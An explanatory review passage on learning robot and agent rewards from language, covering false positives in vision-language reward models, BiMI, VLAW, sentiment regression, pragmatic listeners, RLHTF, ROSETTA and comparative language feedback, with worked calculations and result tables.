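Suppose that 1% of the action sequences a planner considers would complete the task. The reward model gives all of these a high score, but it also gives a high score to 1% of the failures. On a balanced test set, this model would be 99.5% accurate. Yet about half of the planner's high-scoring sequences would be failures, since

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 0.50$$

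If only 0.1% of the sequences succeeded, about 91% of the high-scoring ones would be failures. This is the situation at the start of training, when the agent hardly ever succeeds.

False negatives have a milder effect than false positives. If the model misses half of the successes but never rewards a failure, the agent just needs about twice as many attempts to earn a reward.

Reinforcement learning makes the imbalance worse. Once an agent has found an unearned reward, it repeats the behaviour and explores less elsewhere. LOReL's planner starts afresh each time, so it doesn't reinforce such behaviour. It also compares at most 144 sequences per plan on the real robot. But it can exploit errors in the video model as well as in the reward model. If the video model wrongly predicts that a push will open the drawer, the reward model will correctly give the predicted image a high score.

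### Rewards for falling off a cliff

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that false positives harm learning more than false negatives. They study long tasks with a list of instructions, where a vision-language model rewards the agent for following the current instruction. When the agent has collected enough reward for one instruction, the system moves on to the next, so a false positive can also make the agent skip a step.

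In their theoretical argument, the reward is an estimate $h(s)$ of $V^*(s)$, the total discounted reward that the best policy would receive from state $s$. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the goal is $k$ steps away, $V^*(s) = \gamma^k$. Suppose the model wrongly counts an instruction as complete, so the agent seems to be 50 steps from the goal but must go back and is really 100 steps away. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimate is 0.61 and the true value is 0.37.

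Huang and colleagues then use a result by Cheng and colleagues from 2021, which limits how much worse the agent can become because of errors in $h$. This loss is at most

$$(1-\beta)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big[V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\big[h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big]\right)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $\tilde V^*$ is the best value possible under the modified reward. The number $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower $\beta$ gives the estimate more influence.

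The first sum covers the states that the best policy visits, and it grows when $h$ is too low. But $h$ can't fall below zero, so this sum is never larger than it would be if $h$ were zero everywhere. The second sum covers the states that the agent visits. It can't be positive as long as $h$ is pessimistic, meaning that no state's estimate exceeds the reward for the best next action plus the discounted estimate for what follows. A single false positive can break this condition.

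This argument concerns an upper limit. When the condition fails, the guarantee no longer holds, but the agent may still learn well, so the case depends largely on the experiments.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned vision-language models on expert play in Montezuma's Revenge, Minigrid (a grid world in which the agent has to visit objects in order) and Crafter (a two-dimensional survival game). They then tested the models on altered pairs of trajectories and instructions. The models still gave high scores when a trajectory ran backwards, when the instruction began with "do not", or when two steps came in the wrong order. Agents trained with these scores received rewards over large parts of the map and, in Montezuma's Revenge, even for falling off cliffs.

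The table shows the scores of agents trained with different additions to the game's own reward. The novelty reward, DEIR, rewards the agent for new observations and uses no language. The language reward here is Huang and colleagues' version of PixL2R, which scores the current frame. BiMI is their fix for false positives.

| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
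| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Language | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.40 |
| Language with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 7.95 |
| Language and novelty | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Language with BiMI, and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Without BiMI, the language reward did worse than no added reward in all three games. A second language reward, which compares changes in the agent's situation with the instruction, also did worse in all three, though only slightly in Montezuma's Revenge (0.150).

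The models made both false positives and false negatives, so these results do not show that the false positives caused the harm. Huang and colleagues therefore built an artificial reward that was correct by design and added errors to it. In one version, they removed a share of the correct rewards. In the other, they kept every correct reward and added one-off rewards of 0.1 at wrong locations covering the same share of the map. The false positives lowered the final score more. But a map has far more locations than a task has subgoals, so the same share meant more false rewards than missing ones. The experiment shows that many small false rewards can do more harm than missing some correct ones, but not how the harm from a single false reward compares with that from a single missing one.

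The findings also don't transfer directly to the original PixL2R. Huang and colleagues describe the earlier methods as rewarding the agent repeatedly, up to a cap, whenever its score is above a threshold. Potential-based shaping takes the reward back when the score drops, so an agent can't keep gaining from the same false positive, though it could still waste time on one. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their long tasks with very sparse rewards may exaggerate the effect, and that rewarding partly correct behaviour can sometimes help exploration.

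### One-time rewards and thresholds

The first of BiMI's two parts gives a reward of 1 only once per instruction, when the score passes a high threshold. To set the threshold, Huang and colleagues score a set of correctly matched pairs and choose a value that a fixed share of them, say 90%, will pass. This limits false negatives but doesn't guarantee a low rate of false positives, because the calibration uses no mismatched pairs. How many mismatched pairs pass depends on how much their scores overlap with those of the matched pairs.

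The second part reduces the reward for instructions that the model detects too often. Huang and colleagues measure the share of time steps in the previous round of training at which the model classified the instruction as fulfilled, and subtract that share from the reward. If the model detects "climbing the ladder" at 40% of steps, the reward drops from 1 to 0.6. The reward for an instruction detected at 2% of steps is still 0.98.

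BiMI roughly tripled the score in Minigrid. It helped a little in Montezuma's Revenge, where combining it with the novelty reward worked much better than either alone. In Crafter, it made the language reward worse. The one-time reward by itself had raised the Crafter score from 9.40 to 10.7, so the subtraction seems to be the problem, perhaps because a survival game requires some actions very often. No version with a language reward came close to the 16.8 that agents in Crafter achieved without any added reward.

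*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold to choose training examples for a robot policy. The policy acts inside a video-prediction model, which produces large numbers of simulated attempts at tasks such as stacking blocks or opening a book. For each attempt, a vision-language model then answers whether the robot completed the instruction. An attempt counts as a success if the probability of "yes" is above a threshold $\alpha$, so raising $\alpha$ makes the test stricter. The policy learns to imitate only the successes.

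A strict threshold makes sense because a false positive teaches the policy to copy a failure, while a false negative only discards an attempt that the system can easily replace. Suppose 40% of imagined attempts succeed. If a low threshold accepts 95% of the successes and 20% of the failures, 24% of the training examples will be failures. If a higher threshold accepts 70% of the successes and 5% of the failures, that share falls to about 10%, but the system must generate about a third more imagined attempts to get the same number of real successes.

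But no threshold can correct a misleading video. Guo and colleagues note that video-prediction models tend to predict success too often, because they are trained mostly on successful demonstrations. The judge may then correctly label the video a success even though the same actions would fail on the real robot. They therefore collected attempts by the real robot, including failures, and used them to fine-tune both the video model and the judge. The policy's success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points after it was trained on real and imagined successes, and Guo and colleagues attribute 11.6 of those points to the imagined ones.

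## Turning free-form comments into rewards

A critique expresses how good or bad behaviour is, so it can change an agent's reward without a separate command. A program has to estimate how favourable the comment is and work out what it refers to. "Good job" refers to everything the agent just did, "the last step is horrible" to one moment, and "go to the door" to a place the agent may never have visited.

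### Sentiment about features

In the chat game with coloured shapes, Sumers and colleagues later replaced the human learner with programs. The robot collected objects in one of four corners, and each object was worth between −10 and 10 points. An object's colour determined the sign of its value, and its shape determined the magnitude.

Sumers and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of pink objects collected. The program has to estimate the weights $w$. It turns each comment into a sentiment score $\zeta$, which is positive for praise and negative for criticism, and a list $f$ of the features that the comment concerns. How it fills in $f$ depends on the kind of comment:

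- For "Keep it up excellent", $f$ contains the features of the objects that the robot just collected.
- For "Top left would have been better", it contains the features of the objects in the top left corner.
- For "I think Yellow is bad", it contains only the feature "yellow".

The program then fits a linear regression in which the features explain the sentiment:

$$\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(f^\top w,\ \sigma^2)$$

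Suppose there are only two features, pink and blue. The robot collects three pink objects and one blue one, and the teacher writes "Good job", which gets a score of 4. The entries of $f$ add up to 1, so the comment implies that

$$0.75\,w_{\text{pink}} + 0.25\,w_{\text{blue}} \approx 4$$

This is true if both colours are worth 4, but also if pink is worth 8 and blue −8. In the next round, the teacher writes "Blue is bad", which has a score of −8 and implies that $w_{\text{blue}} \approx -8$. The table shows the program's estimates if both weights start at 0 with a variance of 25 and the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 0.5, as in the experiment.

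| | Pink | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Before any comment | 0 | 0 |
| After "Good job" | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| After "Blue is bad" | 7.7 | −7.8 |

After the first comment, blue gets some of the credit for a good round. The second comment mentions only blue, but it also raises the estimate for pink, because if blue objects are bad, the praise must have been for the pink ones.

Sumers and colleagues took the scores from VADER, a program that rates the sentiment of social media posts, and multiplied them by 30. "I think Yellow is bad" scored −16, lower than any object's true value. An error in the overall scale does little harm, since the best choice of objects depends mostly on the weights' relative values. A bigger problem is that VADER measures how strongly a comment is worded, so a teacher who writes "excellent" about a small improvement and "good" about a large one will distort the weights.

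### What teachers leave out

Many comments contain no sentiment. A teacher who writes just "pink circles" almost certainly means that pink circles are good, but VADER gives the phrase a score of 0. The regression then treats the comment as evidence that pink circles are worth nothing.

Sumers and colleagues compared three learners. The "literal" learner uses the regression described above. The "pragmatic" learner adds two assumptions about how people teach. The first is that a neutral comment counts as praise, so it gets a score of 15. The second is that teachers mention whatever matters, so the learner lowers the weights of all features that a comment does not mention. The third learner is a small neural network, trained on 388 rounds of the original game between people, that predicts the weights directly from the teacher's words and the objects collected.

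They then recruited 148 new teachers and paired each with one of the programs. The table gives the average score over ten rounds, as a percentage of the highest possible score. "Recorded comments" means the program learned from messages teachers had sent to human learners in the original game.

| Learner | Recorded comments | Live teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
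| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Human | | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner beat the literal one by an estimated 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). It also came close to the human learners, but that comparison is less informative because the humans could learn something about the objects' values from seeing their own scores, and some of them ignored their teachers.

The pragmatic assumptions helped most with comments about features. When Sumers and colleagues tested the learners on a random mix of these comments from many teachers, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2 and the literal learner 40.6. The neural network did better than the literal learner on a mix of all comments (47.6 against 40.5), but had no clear advantage with a single live teacher, possibly because it was more sensitive to individual teachers' habits. It also handled comments criticising a feature badly, because its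 training data contained few of them.

The assumption about unmentioned features can fail when several things are good and the teacher mentions only one. In this game, the learner had eight seconds per round and could reach only one corner, so teachers had good reason to mention the best objects first. Someone commenting on a long robot video, however, may mention whatever happened last.

### Why the speaker chose this sentence

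The pragmatic learner's two rules are a shortcut for a more general method, which asks what reward would have led the speaker to choose this sentence in this situation. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, use this method for booking flights. Their program represents a user's preferences as weights $\theta$ and updates its estimate by Bayes' rule after an utterance $u$ about a set of flights $M$:

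$$p(\theta \mid u, M) \propto p(u \mid \theta, M)\; p(\theta)$$

The term $p(u \mid \theta, M)$ is a model of the speaker. Lin and colleagues assume that people speak partly to get the right flight now and partly to explain what they like in general:

$$p(u \mid \theta, M) = \alpha\, p_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta, M) + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta)$$

Suppose the only JetBlue flight on offer is also the most expensive, and the user asks for "the JetBlue flight". The user may like JetBlue or may like expensive flights, perhaps because they are more comfortable. Either preference would lead to the same flight, so the choice doesn't show which preference the user has.

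The user's wording can help the program infer what they like. "The JetBlue flight" and "the most expensive flight" identify the flight equally well, so $p_{\text{action}}$ is 0.5 for both kinds of user. Suppose someone who likes JetBlue would mention the airline 90% of the time when explaining their preferences, and someone who likes expensive flights would mention it only 10% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the probability of saying "the JetBlue flight" is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.7$ for the first user and 0.3 for the second. If both kinds of user were equally likely beforehand, the program now assigns a 70% probability to the user liking JetBlue.

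A program that used only the chosen flight ($\alpha = 1$) would stay at 50%. One that used only the words, read as a statement of preferences ($\alpha = 0$), would go up to 90%, which is too confident if the user mentioned the airline just to identify the flight.

To test the method, Lin and colleagues paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. One worker, the user, received a hidden reward made up of eight numbers, one for each flight feature, such as price or number of stops. Each number was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, so there were 390,625 possible rewards. The pair saw three flights at a time, and the user described the best one. In later rounds with new flights, the other worker could guess or ask for another description. The workers produced 2,568 utterances in 813 games. Some were about one flight ("i like the flight that is \$64") and others were about preferences ("anything but american").

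Lin and colleagues then measured how often each program's estimated reward was highest for the user's best flight in each of 1,000 new sets of three flights. Random choice would be right a third of the time.

| What the program used | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| The flight that the user meant | 52.8% |
| The words as a statement of preferences | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |
| Exact knowledge of three of the eight numbers | 60.2% |

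Using both the words and the flight choices was significantly better than using either alone. The gain over the words alone was only 1.3 percentage points, but it was larger in longer games. People tend to keep mentioning the same few features, while each new choice of flight gives some information about all eight. The words are therefore more useful early on, and the choices become about as useful later.

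Identifying the purpose of each sentence could make the program more accurate. When Lin and colleagues used the true reward to select the better of the two single-source programs in each round, accuracy rose to 62.9%. In practice, the program has to infer whether "the cheap jetblue flight" expresses a liking for JetBlue or only points to a flight. Accuracy may also be lower for ordinary users, because the test set consisted of the 91 games in which the workers had communicated best.

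### Instructions or statements about the reward

People can tell an agent what to do or what they value. Sumers and colleagues studied this choice in 2022 with a mushroom-picking game. A guide, who knows what each colour and texture is worth, gives a tourist one piece of advice. The advice can be an instruction, such as "take the spotted red mushroom", or a statement about the reward, such as "blue mushrooms are worth −2".

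The better choice depends on how many decisions the tourist will make with this advice, a number called the horizon $H$. The guide can see the first patch of mushrooms but not the later ones, so the average value of an utterance is

$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{future}}$$

With $H = 1$, only the present patch matters, and an instruction to take its best mushroom is ideal. With $H = 4$, three-quarters of the value comes from patches that the guide hasn't seen. There are nine kinds of mushroom and each patch has three, so the mushroom named in an instruction appears in only a third of the later patches. In the rest, a tourist who takes the instruction literally has to choose at random. But a statement about blue mushrooms helps in any patch that has both blue and non-blue mushrooms.

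In one experiment, 99 participants gave 2,772 pieces of advice to a tourist. They mostly chose instructions when the tourist would visit one patch and statements about the reward when the tourist would visit more than one. Participants picked their advice from menus, so the results don't show how they would have worded it themselves.

An instruction still gives some information about values, since the guide would presumably recommend only a good mushroom. Sumers and colleagues built a pragmatic listener that estimates both the guide's reward and the horizon the guide had in mind. It earned an average of 0.94 points per mushroom in future patches, compared with 0.79 for a literal listener. Most of the improvement came from instructions. Two pragmatic listeners that assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 and 0.91, so a listener that misjudges the speaker's purpose earns less.

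If the agent will later act without supervision, this suggests asking commenters for statements about what is good or bad. "Turn left here" may correct the current attempt, but "stay away from the stairs" also applies in other rooms.

### From a comment to labelled states

A regression on features requires someone to list the features in advance and connect words to them. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues instead use a language model to link a comment to particular states and label those states as good or bad. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from Human Text Feedback (RLHTF). An earlier version appeared at a workshop as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Text Feedback* (Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2024).

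In their main experiment, an agent moves through a grid of 5 by 10 cells that represents a house. It takes ten steps, each to the right or up. Participants see a grey target path that the agent does not know, and they try to get the agent to follow it. The grid also contains pictures of four household objects, such as a clock or a couch, which serve as landmarks. Each round has six steps:

1. The agent follows the path with the highest estimated reward.
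2. A participant looks at the agent's path and writes a comment.
3. The program sends the comment to a language model, GPT-4o, along with the list of cells the agent visited and the names and positions of the landmarks.
4. The language model classifies the comment's intent, for example as an evaluation of the path or an instruction for the next one.
5. It then returns a list of cells, each labelled 1 (good) or 0 (bad).
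6. The program updates its reward estimates for those cells and computes the best path again.

For example, one participant wrote that steps 1 and 2 were correct and that the agent should "Go above the clock". The language model can look up the first two cells in the list of visited cells and label them as good. It can also use the clock's position to identify the cell above it, b3 (columns have letters and rows have numbers, as in chess), and label that cell as good.

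The program represents its belief about each cell as a beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown probability. Every cell starts with Beta(0.5, 0.5), which has a mean of 0.5. Each "good" label adds 1 to the first number and each "bad" label adds 1 to the second, so after $g$ good and $b$ bad labels the estimated reward is

$$\frac{0.5 + g}{1 + g + b}$$

One comment of praise raises a cell's estimate from 0.5 to $1.5/2 = 0.75$, and one criticism lowers it from 0.5 to $0.5/2 = 0.25$. If the cell receives one of each, the estimate returns to 0.5. A second comment of praise adds less than the first, raising the estimate from 0.75 to $2.5/3 \approx 0.83$.

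The agent takes the path with the highest total. An unmentioned cell keeps its estimate of 0.5, so the agent prefers it to a criticised one. Criticism therefore sends the agent to unexplored cells, while praise for an unvisited cell can send it straight to the right one.

### Why attribution matters

Two conditions in the experiment used no language and show the value of linking feedback to individual states. In the first, a simulated teacher reported the true total reward of each path, and the program divided it equally among the path's cells. If seven of ten steps were correct, the three wrong ones got as much credit as the others. In the second, the teacher reported the true reward of each visited cell. After four rounds, agents in the second condition made less than half as many errors as those in the first.

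Treating a comment as a single score can also lose information. In "the start is good, but the end is bad", the praise and the criticism may cancel out, although the comment tells us about every part of the path. RLHTF can label the two halves differently.

Comments can refer to cells that the agent has never visited, an advantage over even perfect rewards for every visited cell. After one comment from participants who had received guidance on what to write, the agent's error fell by 42%, more than with the true reward for each visited cell. After four rounds, the true reward performed better on average, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.18).

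### What the guidance forbade

The first participants received only a general request for feedback, and they often referred to things that weren't in the language model's prompt. One wrote "follow the gray path until you reach the star", which is clear to anyone who can see the picture. But the agent has to discover where the gray path is, so the program can't include the path's location in the prompt, and the language model can't translate the comment into cells.

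Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore gave another group of participants a short list of what to avoid:

- They should not compare the path with earlier attempts, because the prompt contains only the latest one.
- They should not mention the grey path, the star or the yellow circle that marks the start.
- They should not describe movements, such as "go up, up, right, up", because the reward model scores cells and not actions.

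The guidance also explained that comments work when they refer to a position in the path ("step number 6 is good") or relative to the furniture, and say whether it is good or bad. Comments averaged 17.5 words without guidance and 17.3 with it, so the guidance did not make people write more.

### Results with 26 participants

The study had 26 participants, most of them university students. Each used two of the four methods that involve people, for up to eight target paths and four rounds per path. The table shows how often the agent then followed the target path exactly.

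| Feedback | Runs | Exact path |
|---|---|---|
| Comments with guidance | 51 | 25.5% |
| Comments without guidance | 45 | 0% |
| Pairwise preferences | 56 | 0% |
| Sentiment about the whole path | 41 | 0% |
| True total reward of the path | 50 | 0% |
| True reward of each visited cell | 50 | 25.0% |

The 25.5% figure corresponds to 13 of 51 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 16% to 39%. But the runs came from about half of the 26 participants, so a few who wrote especially clearly could account for many of the successes, and the interval should be wider. The 25.0% in the last row can't be exact for 50 runs, since that would mean 12.5 successes, so it probably comes from a different number of runs.

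Pairwise preferences could hardly have produced an exact match. Ten steps with two possible moves each allow up to 1,024 paths, but four answers to two-option questions can distinguish at most 16 cases, so even a perfect method would rarely identify the whole path. The average number of wrong steps is a fairer measure. On this measure, comments with guidance were also significantly better than preferences (p = 0.002), but comments without guidance were not (p = 0.55). In this study, free-form comments outperformed preferences only when people knew what the program could use.

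The sentiment condition also tests only part of the regression method from the chat game, which Martín-Urcelay and colleagues cite as the condition's source. They asked participants for a verdict such as "it is horrible" or "amazing", and the program applied it to every cell on the path. The original method could also use comments about features and alternatives, which this condition did not collect.

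### How accurate the labels were

Because the researchers know the target path, they can check every label. A label is correct if it marks a cell on the path as good or a cell off the path as bad. With guidance, 70.6% of labels were correct, compared with 63.7% for the preference method, which labels every cell where two paths differ.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues report that guidance increased the accuracy of the labels by 19.1%, but they don't give the accuracy without guidance. If they mean percentage points, that accuracy was $70.6 - 19.1 = 51.5\%$. If they mean a relative increase, it was $70.6/1.191 \approx 59.3\%$. Percentage points seem more likely, because they also describe the difference between 70.6% and 63.7% as "6.9%".

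Labels that are only 51.5% accurate could still be useful, because the target path covers only about a fifth of the grid. If half of the cells labelled as good are really on the path, a cell with that label is more than twice as likely to be on the path as a cell chosen at random. This may be why agents still improved with unguided comments.

Even with guidance, people gave very different feedback. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues compared the labels derived from different participants' comments on the same target paths. They divided the number of labels two participants shared by the total number of distinct labels from the pair. The average was 0.10 without guidance and 0.22 with it. Some of this variation between people is harmless, because two people can correctly comment on different parts of a path.

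A better language model helps, but in this experiment it did not make up for a lack of guidance. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues gave the same comments to six other models. With guided comments, the agent found the exact path in 9.8% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 31.4% (sonar-reasoning) of runs. With unguided comments, the best result was 8.8%, with GPT-4.5. These models all date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may interpret vague comments better, but no model can locate a grey path that is missing from its input.

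### A robot arm and a Rubik's Cube

The grid is an easy setting for RLHTF. It has 50 cells, every cell is either right or wrong, and the program can store a separate estimate for each. Most environments have too many states for this, so Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also tested a version that trains a neural network on the labelled states. The network can then estimate the reward of states nobody has commented on.

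The first test used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints that must move its fingertip to a target. The researchers added coloured circles and a time display to the video, so a person could write "Go to the left of the blue circle" or criticise the movement "from frame 4 to 8". If the language model returned only part of a state, such as the fingertip's position without the joint angles, the program filled in the rest at random from states it had observed. Ten comments increased the agent's reward by 40%. The agent did much better than with ten pairwise preferences, but worse than with the true reward.

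The language model did not receive the target's position or the arm's distance from it, so it had to rely on the comments. But the researchers added this information back before training the reward network. That network only had to learn that a short distance is good, which is much easier than finding the target from comments alone. The preference method's networks also received this information, so the comparison is still fair.

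In the second test, the agent had to turn a Rubik's Cube until the front face showed an orange X. Ten comments were enough to teach it this, while an agent trained on the true reward got stuck with three of the five squares correct. The true reward gave points for each correct square, and the agent apparently found no way to improve without first losing points. A person could respond to what the agent was doing and mention the missing squares.

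One of the authors wrote all the comments in the Reacher test, and one also wrote the ten comments for the orange X, so the results don't show how well other people could teach these agents. An author knows exactly what the language model can interpret, and the grid experiment showed that this knowledge matters. All ten comments on the cube also state the goal, for instance "5 orange squares in the shape of an X". These statements may have contributed as much to the success as the criticism of particular moves. The Reacher result comes from only three runs, each with a different target.

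RLHTF also requires somebody to write a prompt for each environment that explains what the states mean and gives examples of how to label them. Object detection software found the landmarks in the grid automatically, but the researchers had to add them to the scene in Reacher. This manual work replaces writing a reward function and may take less skill, but a mistake in the prompt can affect every comment.

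### Comments that depend on earlier ones

RLHTF instructs people not to refer to earlier attempts, but people often do this in conversation. After asking a robot to put the purple cube at the bottom of a stack, someone might write only "Actually red". *ROSETTA* (Srivastava, Wang and colleagues) presents a method that accepts such comments. People watch a video of a simulated robot arm and write what they want changed, and language models turn their comments into code for a new reward function.

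ROSETTA has three stages. In the first, GPT-4o receives the comment, the earlier comments, and images and data from the latest attempt, and rewrites the comment so that it makes sense on its own. "Actually red" becomes a request to put the red cube at the bottom instead of the purple one. In the second, GPT-4o plans the steps that deserve a reward, such as picking up the green cube and placing it on the red one. In the third, o1-mini writes several versions of the reward code. Each time code is generated, the system trains a separate policy on each of up to three versions, and the person picks the best result from the videos.

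Srivastava and colleagues tested ROSETTA on 116 comments in sequences of two to four. In 86% of cases, people were more satisfied with the new behaviour than with the old. For comments that depended on context, the share was about 85%, and it fell to 70% without the rewriting stage. People chose from several policies, so the figures would presumably be lower if ROSETTA had produced only one.

Reward code can also express preferences that are hard to attach to individual grid states. In response to "Way too fast. Let's slow it down", ROSETTA added a penalty for speeds above a limit. However, the code needs variables for whatever the comment mentions, such as a ball's speed. A simulator provides these variables, but in tests on a real robot the researchers had to estimate cube positions from camera images.

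Training can succeed even when the reward code does not match the comment. Srivastava and colleagues found that ROSETTA sometimes largely ignored an unusually worded comment and returned the previous reward function with small changes. Because the code also defined success, the new policy had a high success rate even though the robot did not do what the person had asked. In a reverse case, one person asked the robot to push a ball to a place next to a bin instead of picking it up, and then preferred a policy with a success rate of zero, which pushed the ball too gently to get it there. The policies with high success rates had picked the ball up.

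## Comparisons explained in words

RLHTF and ROSETTA learn from comments alone. Other methods still ask people to compare two behaviours, which people find easy, and use words to add what the choice leaves out. Tien, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Robot Behavior via Comparative Language Feedback*, give the example of a user who wants a robot to move quickly but stay away from fragile objects. One trajectory is fast but passes close to the objects, and the other keeps clear of them but is slow, so choosing either one conveys only one of the user's two preferences.

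### The Bradley-Terry model

Preference methods usually convert choices into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that a person prefers trajectory $\tau_A$ to trajectory $\tau_B$ with probability

$$P(\tau_A \succ \tau_B) = \frac{e^{r(\tau_A)}}{e^{r(\tau_A)} + e^{r(\tau_B)}} = \sigma\big(r(\tau_A) - r(\tau_B)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for a whole trajectory and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A leads by 1, it is 73%, and if A leads by 2, it is 88%.

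Training minimises $-\ln P$ for the choices that people made, which is the same cross-entropy loss as for a relatedness model. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Each score is a single number that has to cover speed, safety and everything else the person cares about.

### A comment as a direction of improvement

In Yang and colleagues' method, the user watches one trajectory and types how it should change, for example "move farther from the stove". The program treats this as a preference for an improved trajectory over the one the user saw. The improved trajectory is imaginary, so the program needs a way to represent it.

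An encoder turns each trajectory into a list of numbers $\phi$, and a pre-trained language model, T5, turns each sentence $l$ into a list $\psi_l$ of the same length. The training data are pairs of trajectories with a sentence that describes how B differs from A, and the loss is

$$L_{\text{align}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\psi_l^\top(\phi_B - \phi_A)\big)$$

Suppose the lists had only two numbers, one for speed and one for distance from the stove, and "move faster" were $(1, 0)$. If B is faster than A by 0.5 and equally far from the stove, the product is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. If B is slower by 0.5, the loss is 0.97. Minimising the loss therefore makes each sentence's list point from the first trajectory's list towards the second's. In the real encoder, nobody assigns meanings to the individual numbers.

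Another term keeps each $\psi_l$ close to length 1, so a comment mainly sets the direction of the step. For example, "slightly farther" leads to a step of about the same size as "much farther".

For new trajectories and sentences, the product had the correct sign in 84.9% of cases in one simulated environment and 82.9% in another. Guessing would give 50% in both. When Yang and colleagues kept T5 fixed and trained only the trajectory encoder, accuracy fell to 76% and 73%.

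### Learning a reward from the comments

When a user gives comment $l_i$ on trajectory $\tau_i$, the program represents the improved trajectory as $\phi_i + \psi_{l_i}$. It then applies the Bradley-Terry model in two ways. The improved trajectory should score higher than the one shown, and also higher than the trajectories that other sentences $l'$ would have led to. The second rule assumes, like the pragmatic learner in the chat game, that people mention what matters most to them. With $n$ comments and $k$ alternative sentences for each, the loss is

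$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ln\sigma\big(r(\phi_i+\psi_{l_i})-r(\phi_i)\big)+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln\sigma\big(r(\phi_i+\psi_{l_i})-r(\phi_i+\psi_{l'_{ij}})\big)\Big]$$

The two parts are easiest to interpret if the reward is a weighted sum, $r(\phi) = w^\top\phi$. The first part favours weights with $w^\top\psi_l > 0$, so "move farther from the stove" implies that more distance increases the reward. The second favours $w^\top\psi_l > w^\top\psi_{l'}$, which implies that distance matters more than speed or anything else the user could have mentioned.

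If $r$ is a weighted sum, the trajectory $\phi_i$ drops out of both conditions. A user who wants a medium speed would say "faster" about one trajectory and "slower" about another, and the two comments would cancel. Yang and colleagues use a neural network for $r$, which can in principle learn that a medium speed is best.

The second part also produces errors like the false negatives of relatedness models, because an alternative sentence may mean the same as the user's comment, yet training pushes the model to score the two differently. The 496 sentences for the real robot describe increases or decreases in three features. If they are spread evenly over these six possible changes, about one alternative in six rewords the user's comment.

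In simulation, the two parts of the loss worked better together than either did alone, and comments led to a good reward after fewer queries than preferences did. But the simulated user most often mentioned the feature with the largest weighted gap between the current trajectory and the best one. The second part of the loss is based on nearly the same assumption, so the simulation favours the method.

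### Whether typing takes longer than choosing

Yang and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a real robot arm, which had to take a spoon off a wall without passing over a pan. Each participant answered 20 queries with comments and 20 with pairwise preferences. Half started with comments and half with preferences. After every five queries, they rated the trajectory with the highest learned reward. Over the whole session, these ratings were significantly higher with comments than with preferences (p < 0.05). Scores in a survey afterwards were also higher for comments, by 23.9% on average.

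A query took 11.3% less time with comments, even with the typing included. This is possible because the participant watched one trajectory instead of two. If watching a trajectory takes time $v$ and choosing takes time $c$, a preference takes $2v + c$. A comment then takes $0.887(2v+c)$, which leaves

$$0.887(2v+c) - v = 0.774v + 0.887c$$

for thinking and typing. Writing the comment therefore took longer than choosing, but the extra time was less than it would take to watch a second trajectory. The saving depends on how long the recordings are. With three-second clips like those for LEARN, typing a sentence would take far longer than watching a second clip.

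Nine of the ten participants found comments time-efficient, while only one said the same of preferences, although more people considered preferences convenient (eight against six). In this study, the comments both added information and saved time. But the same ten people had already practised giving comments in an earlier experiment, which may have influenced the comparison. The time per query also excludes the time researchers spent recording 321 robot trajectories and choosing which features the comments could address. GPT-3.5 produced the training sentences by rewording short templates, so the method has been trained without descriptions from crowd workers.

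### Choosing which trajectory to show

Yang and colleagues picked the trajectories at random. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, instead show the trajectory $\tau$ whose comment should reveal most about the user's reward weights $w$. They measure this by the expected information gain,

$$H(l \mid \tau) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(l \mid \tau, w)\big]$$

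where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is high when the program can't predict the comment. The second is low when a user with known preferences would have a clear answer. A good query is therefore hard for the program to predict but easy for the user to answer.

Suppose the user cares either only about speed or only about the pan, with equal probability, and can say "faster" or "farther from the pan". If the robot is slow and close to the pan, the comment shows which one the user cares about and gives 1 bit of information. If the robot is fast and close to the pan, a user who cares only about speed has nothing to correct and is equally likely to say either. The probability of hearing "farther" is then 0.75, and the information gain is only $0.81 - 0.5 = 0.31$ bits.

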